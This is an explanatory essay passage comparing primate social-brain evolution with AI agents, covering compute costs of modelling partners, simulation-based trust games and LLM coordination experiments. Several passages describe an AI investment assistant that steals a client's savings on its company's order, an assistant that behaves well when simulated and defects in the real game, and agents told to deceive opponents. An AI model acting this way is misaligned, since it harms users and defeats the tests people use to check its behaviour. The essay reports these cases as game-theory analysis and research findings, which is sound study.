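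Cooperation could also evolve among players who never met twice, if everyone could see enough of their actions. It was much more fragile when players misperceived those actions. Selfish players won once the misperception rate reached 7.5%, because observers formed different beliefs while each assumed that the others had seen the same thing.

Fixed rules could not play these games because the rules need moves labelled as cooperation or defection. The team therefore ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where rules such as tit-for-tat have an advantage. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down when the accident rate exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. A Reciprocator that has seen a partner cooperate for many rounds treats one defection as a probable accident, but the same defection in the first round would make it suspicious.

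The simulations also made the Reciprocator's task easier by giving it a list of possible types that exactly matched those in the competition, which no real animal could know. They did not include a player who knows which round is the last, behaves like a Reciprocator until then, and keeps its money at the end. Such a player would earn slightly more than the real Reciprocators, which counts against the team's argument that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without becoming one.

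The simulations also leave out the burden of the Reciprocator's calculations, which can become very large. If everyone sees every event, it needs to track only one set of shared beliefs. If different events have different witnesses, it needs a separate set for each group of witnesses that occurs. Ten animals can form 1,024 such groups, counting the empty one, and 40 animals about a trillion. A monkey in a troop of 40 would encounter only a tiny fraction of these, but tracking who saw what could still become much harder as its group grew.

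## How far the comparison reaches AI agents

The Bayesian Reciprocator is a computer program, so its calculations use computing time rather than brain tissue. The same is true of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company. Most of them now run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn mainly from text. When two agents negotiate a contract or share a job, each may do better if it can predict what the other will do. Whether those predictions are worth making depends on how much computing time they take, what process favours agents that make them, what one agent can find out about another, and whether the two keep dealing with each other.

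### Paying for each prediction

An ape's brain uses energy every day, whether or not the ape has a rival to outguess. A developer pays to train an AI model once, and every copy benefits. A copy that isn't running takes up only storage. When it runs, its owner pays for the computation it uses, so an agent that reasons about its partner before acting costs more to run than one that acts immediately.

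Training is the closest equivalent to growing a brain, but the benefits of social modelling don't have to justify it. Developers train language models to write, program and answer questions, and the same models can then predict a partner's choices. The energy needed to maintain a brain has a partial equivalent in the size of the model, because a larger model generally needs more computation for every word it produces. If a developer enlarged a model only to make it better at predicting others, its users would need more computation for every task.

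Reasoning more deeply about a partner takes more computation per decision. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents with fixed depths of reasoning. A level-0 agent asks the model for a move. A level-1 agent first predicts what a level-0 partner would do, and a level-2 agent first predicts what a level-1 partner would do. If each step takes one query to the model, these agents need one, two and three queries respectively. An agent that predicts the moves of all three kinds of partner before choosing its own needs seven (1 + 2 + 3 + 1), unless it reuses some of the answers.

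Falling prices make the expense of that extra computation look small. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on an exam of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with a model from January 2025, and $0.0004 with one released less than 18 months later. At that rate of 13-fold a year, the price of seven queries falls to the original price of one in about nine months. Biology has no similar decline, since a neuron needs about as much energy in a human as in a mouse.

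The tests cover maths, science and game puzzles, not dealings with a partner, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating their figures as exact. The price decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when AI first reaches a score to 32% a quarter two years later. More importantly, the figures track the price of a fixed level of ability, while partners keep getting stronger. Predicting an agent by running a copy of it costs about as much as the agent's own decision. If owners spend their savings on longer reasoning, the price of predicting their agents won't fall.

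### Training, copying and choice

Natural selection has no exact equivalent among AI agents. Training adjusts a model to do better at whatever its developer rewards, the developer decides which version to release, and users decide which one to run and what to tell it. Each step could favour agents that predict others well, but only if someone wants that ability or profits from it. A developer can also choose against it, for example by training a model not to deceive even when deception would be advantageous. Developers are therefore more like the researchers who bred guppies for brain weight than like natural selection. Users come closer to natural selection when they keep switching to whichever agent earns them the most.

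Copying is also much faster than breeding. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, genes for learning took thousands of generations to spread, whereas a company can switch all its agents to a new model in a day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Many of them would be copies of the same few models.

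Copies of a model don't share interests the way related animals do. One copy can act for the buyer and another for the seller in the same deal, and neither client wants its agent to be generous to the other side. Users who pick the agent that gets them better terms may therefore favour one that can exploit copies of itself.

### Running a copy before trusting it

A monkey can judge a companion only by how it behaves. An AI agent may be able to read another agent's code or run a copy of it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analysed games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other in this way.

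In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that will invest the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the savings and the profit for Bobble, so Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she declines the offer and neither gains anything.

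Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a test environment and find out what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would never defect. But then she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would gain by defecting again. In equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six and nothing otherwise, an average of $25,000, the same as it earns by cooperating. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so blind trust costs Alice an average of $7,000, the same as the price of simulating.

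Repeating the calculation with other prices gives the following results.

| Price of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

If simulating Bobble costs more than $20,000, Alice does better by walking out. Below that price, cheaper simulation makes Bobble more honest but doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because how often she does so depends only on what Bobble stands to gain by defecting. The share of inspectors in the earlier inspection example was fixed in the same way. If these games are a fair guide, cheaper computation should lead to fewer dishonest agents but not to more checking.

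Simulation makes trust possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. There is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating. The theory also assumes that the assistant can't tell when someone is simulating it, or can't act on that knowledge. An assistant that recognised the simulation could cooperate in it and then steal the money in the real game.

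Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation allows both players to do better in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games it can do harm. If one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Both players can lose if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it, as in this game, where the first number is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's:

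| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so she can expect him to choose it. She chooses down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she is likely to simulate him, however, he can choose right, knowing that she will see this and choose up. He then gets 2, and she gets 1 minus the payoff she gives up to simulate him. Alice would do better if everyone knew that she couldn't simulate him.

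### Agents that choose at random

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so running a copy of an agent may show only what it is likely to do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a similar trust game. Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and the robot takes $100,000 from Alice if it defects. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but she cannot learn what it will do.

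Alice gains on average from trusting the robot if it cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83%. Once she has spent the $2,000 on simulating it, she can't get the money back, so she will trust any robot above that level, and Bob has no reason to offer a better one. But trusting a robot that cooperates 83% of the time earns her nothing on average, so she would never recover the $2,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate and walks out, as she would if simulation were impossible.

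Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially without it noticing. Suppose partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her only $25,000 if it defects. Full trust is now better than partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob wants her full trust, so he usually offers a robot that cooperates just that often. It earns her about $5,900 on average, more than simulating costs. In the equilibrium, about 8% of Bob's robots always defect, Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially, and both Alice and Bob profit.

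Alice would also need to run her copy many times to learn the robot's cooperation rate. After 100 runs, her estimate would typically be off by three or four percentage points, which is most of the gap between 83% and 88%. The agent she meets may have private instructions or files that her copy lacks.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Reading an agent's code is a more direct way to predict it, but a language model's code reveals little because its behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical weights that researchers can only partly interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions this as an obstacle to conditional cooperation between neural networks. To get round it, each model can write a short, readable program that plays on its behalf, and the programs can then inspect each other.

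Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the names of the strategies, and 84% when they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings.

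Weaker models did much better with extra computation. Mistral Small was right about 40% of the time when it answered directly, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Models were worse at predicting programs that make random choices, as the trust game with the random robot would suggest. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

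The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes one of their coins. Each match had ten stages. At each stage the programs played, and then each model could look at its opponent's program and the results before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive whenever it helped.

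Deceptive agents earned little more than their opponents, despite their instructions. Cooperative agents lost a little to the other two types. The programs read each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the models settled on versions of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game they became more complicated until the last stage.

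This fits the earlier models in which a simple rule is enough for a familiar game. But the language models still took their opponents into account. GPT-4o, which classified the strategies, judged only about 10% of the later ones to be independent of the opponent's previous program. The modelling now happened mostly while a language model was writing its next program, when it had more information, rather than within the program itself. Tit-for-tat is also famous, so Kimi K2 may have reproduced it from its training data rather than worked out that it was a good strategy.

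The researchers put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics to see which instructions would spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their payoffs took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. All the agents ran on the same model, so the calculation shows how selection might act on instructions, but not whether it would favour a larger or more capable model, the equivalent of a larger brain.

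### When social reasoning makes agents worse

Mu and colleagues tested whether deeper reasoning helps agents work together, using Llama 3.3 70B throughout. In their simplest game, two agents choose between two options at the same time, and each scores 5 points if their choices differ. The game lasts 15 rounds and begins with both having made the same choice. Agents also had to cross a small grid without blocking each other, and to cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen in the video game Overcooked.

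| Task | Depths one level apart | Same depth, or two levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently, remembering only the last round (points, best is 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choosing differently, with a count of all past choices (points, best is 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Crossing the grid (steps, 30 means failure) | 6 to 8 | 23 to 30 |
| Cooking (steps, 100 means failure) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

When two level-0 agents have both chosen the first option, each treats the other's choice as fixed and switches to the second, so they clash again. Two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay where they are and clash too. A level-0 and a level-1 agent coordinate immediately, because one switches and the other stays. Going from level 0 to level 1 therefore helps an agent whose partner is at level 0 and hurts one whose partner is at level 1. Two copies of an agent with the same instructions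 do worst, since they reason equally deeply. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau's level-2 players avoided this by trying to infer each other's level.

Mu and colleagues built an agent that does something similar. It tracks how well each of three imagined partners, at levels 0, 1 and 2, has predicted the real partner's moves, and relies on the most accurate one. It scored 70 to 75 points with partners of every fixed level, but two of these agents playing together scored 0 in the simplest game. A second version, which chose among the imagined partners at random but favoured the accurate ones, scored 68 with a copy of itself. The randomness that made it hard for Alice to trust Bob's robot helps identical agents stop making the same mistake.

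Matching depths matters less if there are several good moves. When the team added a third option to the simplest game and made the model's answers more random, agents at levels 0 and 2 scored 64 to 66 points with one round of memory, while agents at levels 1 and 2 scored 47 to 61. The team also paired agents with various unfamiliar partners in the kitchen. The two versions of the adaptive agent took 48 and 49 steps on average, and a conventional reinforcement-learning agent with no explicit model of its partner took 49. Level-2 agents took 60 steps and level-1 agents took 56, but results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance.

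Predicting what others will do helps an agent only if it can act on the prediction. *Position* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers gave language models predictions of their partner's next move, and the models still chose badly. Prompting them to reason about the partner helped, but they did worse than a simple program that learns from a table of past results. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey covering a wider set of tests, similarly concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor the usual ways of adding reasoning reliably improve how they deal with others.

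AI agents' weak results on these tests may mainly reflect what developers have rewarded, and they don't show that agents are incapable of modelling others. Years earlier, an AI system that combined self-play with a language model had reached human-level performance at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Its developers had trained it for that game, whereas most of the tests use general models trained for other things.

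### Deciding when to model a partner

An agent that uses compute for each prediction can skip the ones it doesn't need. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers have worked on how machines should reason about other minds but neglected when they should do it. His example is a US military research programme that built AI coaches for search and rescue teams. The teams could do well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was of little use.

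Gurney proposes that an agent should decide from four conditions:

- how complex the conflict is, which includes the number of parties, their history and what is at stake;
- how far the parties have different information, because if they all know the same things there is nothing to infer;
- whether the situation has an exact solution that the agent could calculate instead;
- how sophisticated the agent itself is.

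The agent also estimates its opponent's sophistication. It starts by assuming that the opponent is like itself and corrects the estimate as it observes the opponent's behaviour. A large difference in sophistication, in either direction, is a reason to start modelling the opponent. Gurney has so far only described this scheme and leaves simulations and experiments with people for later.

The rule about differences seems doubtful. Mu and colleagues' agents failed most completely against partners that reasoned exactly as they did, and an agent following Gurney's rule would see no difference there to act on. Gurney also judges the scheme by how accurate an agent's beliefs become, not by how well the agent does. A more accurate belief is worth working out only if it might change what the agent does, and in Mohlin's model a level-3 player can make the same move as a level-1 player.

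Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory provides a more useful test because it measures the value of simulation in money. To Alice, simulating her partner is worth the $7,000 she would expect to lose by trusting blindly. An agent should model its partner when doing so is worth more than it costs. But it first needs a rough idea of how likely the partner is to defect, perhaps from records of similar deals.

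Experience can also take the place of modelling. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, point out that people handle most everyday interactions by habit and think hard about others only when something unexpected happens. They describe a program for the negotiation game Coloured Trails that learned from records of human play and did about as well as one that explicitly modelled its partner's thinking. In another study, players of a cooperative counting game had to think about their partner to find a strategy, but could then follow it without further thought as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same.

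Habits acquired in training should appeal to developers because they take little computation to use and every copy gets them, whereas explicitly modelling others takes computation in every decision. But a habit will fail when partners or rules change, and Robalino and Robson's model suggests that learning what others want is most valuable then.

### Keeping track of partners

Unlike the bonded primates Dunbar describes, many agents deal with a partner for one task and remember nothing afterwards unless someone stores a record. Records are easy to store, so an agent could keep histories of a million partners, although it would still have to find and read the right one. Agents don't seem to face a limit as rigid as the one Dunbar attributes to the neocortex.

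It is less clear how useful a record is. An agent that learns how a popular model negotiates has learned something about every copy of it, except where their instructions differ, whereas a baboon that learns a rival's habits has learned about only one animal. Unlike a baboon, though, an agent can keep its name while its owner replaces the model behind it overnight, and the record then no longer describes that agent.

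De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, looked for an equivalent of Dunbar's number among language models. They gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions at random. One agent at a time then saw everyone's current opinion and chose again. If the agents didn't all agree after each had chosen about ten times, the group split in two. A group of 150 agents running Llama 3 70B kept splitting until the pieces were small. The team estimates that groups can agree reliably up to about 30 agents for that model, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The limit rose with a model's score on a general knowledge test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

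The team compares this to the link between neocortex and group size in primates, but the experiment measures only how strongly a model follows the majority. If m is one opinion's lead as a share of the group, an agent chooses that opinion with a probability of about

½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

where β is the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority. With β at 2 and a 60–40 split, m is 0.2, and the agent joins the larger side about 69% of the time. A group of N agents agrees quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.3 for a hundred agents and 3.5 for a thousand. A few lines of code that count the opinions and copy the majority would let a group of any size agree, and would contain no information about any individual. The critical size is therefore not a limit on relationships, and its closeness to Dunbar's number for some models is probably a coincidence.

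### Social pressure as a way to build intelligence

Some researchers use the biological hypothesis as a plan for developing AI. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) that AI needs new sources of data more than better ways to learn from existing data. An AI that learns from a fixed collection of data can't learn what is missing from it. One that learns by trial and error in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and stops improving. Other agents keep changing the world, so there is always something new to learn.

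Competition can also set challenges at the right level. A program learning chess only by playing a grandmaster would lose every game and never discover which moves help. If it plays against itself, its opponent is always about as good as it is, and the games get harder as it improves. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect a similar effect from Machiavellian selection, in which agents would become better at predicting others and harder to predict.

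Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe several ways that innovation among interacting agents can stall. In two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players settle on a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and nothing new appears. Copying can crowd out invention, because imitators avoid the effort of inventing, until little is left worth copying. Individuals that become parts of a larger unit tend to become simpler, as may have happened to social wasps. The researchers think lasting progress needs a combination of competition, relationships, and cooperation within larger groups, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet built a system that keeps innovating in this way.

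Self-play has produced skill, but van der Meulen and colleagues note that the programs that mastered chess and Go did so through search and experience, with no explicit model of what their opponents thought. Competition can therefore make an artificial agent much stronger without making it better at understanding others. Social pressure also isn't the only route to general ability. Language models get much of their knowledge from human writing, which is a product of human social life, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out. Developers can therefore use the results of that social history without recreating it.

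The most direct objection is that AI doesn't face the conditions that shaped human minds. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) point out that humans depend on trust and reputation and are vulnerable to exclusion, injury and death. They say that AI needn't follow the same biological principles, and that it might avoid some human weaknesses by not following them. But they are unsure whether a machine can have the advantages of theory of mind without anything like the pressures that produced it in people.

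Human brain evolution is also a single case, with limits of its own. Our ancestors had to feed their brains on what they could find or win, and their children had to survive years of slow growth. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a shortage of energy held back the arms race between rivals. A company can pay for its agents' computation out of other income or investors' money, so an arms race between agents could continue long after the agents' winnings stopped covering its cost. Humphrey expected animals to run out of time for social business, but a company that needs more time for negotiation can run more copies of its agents.
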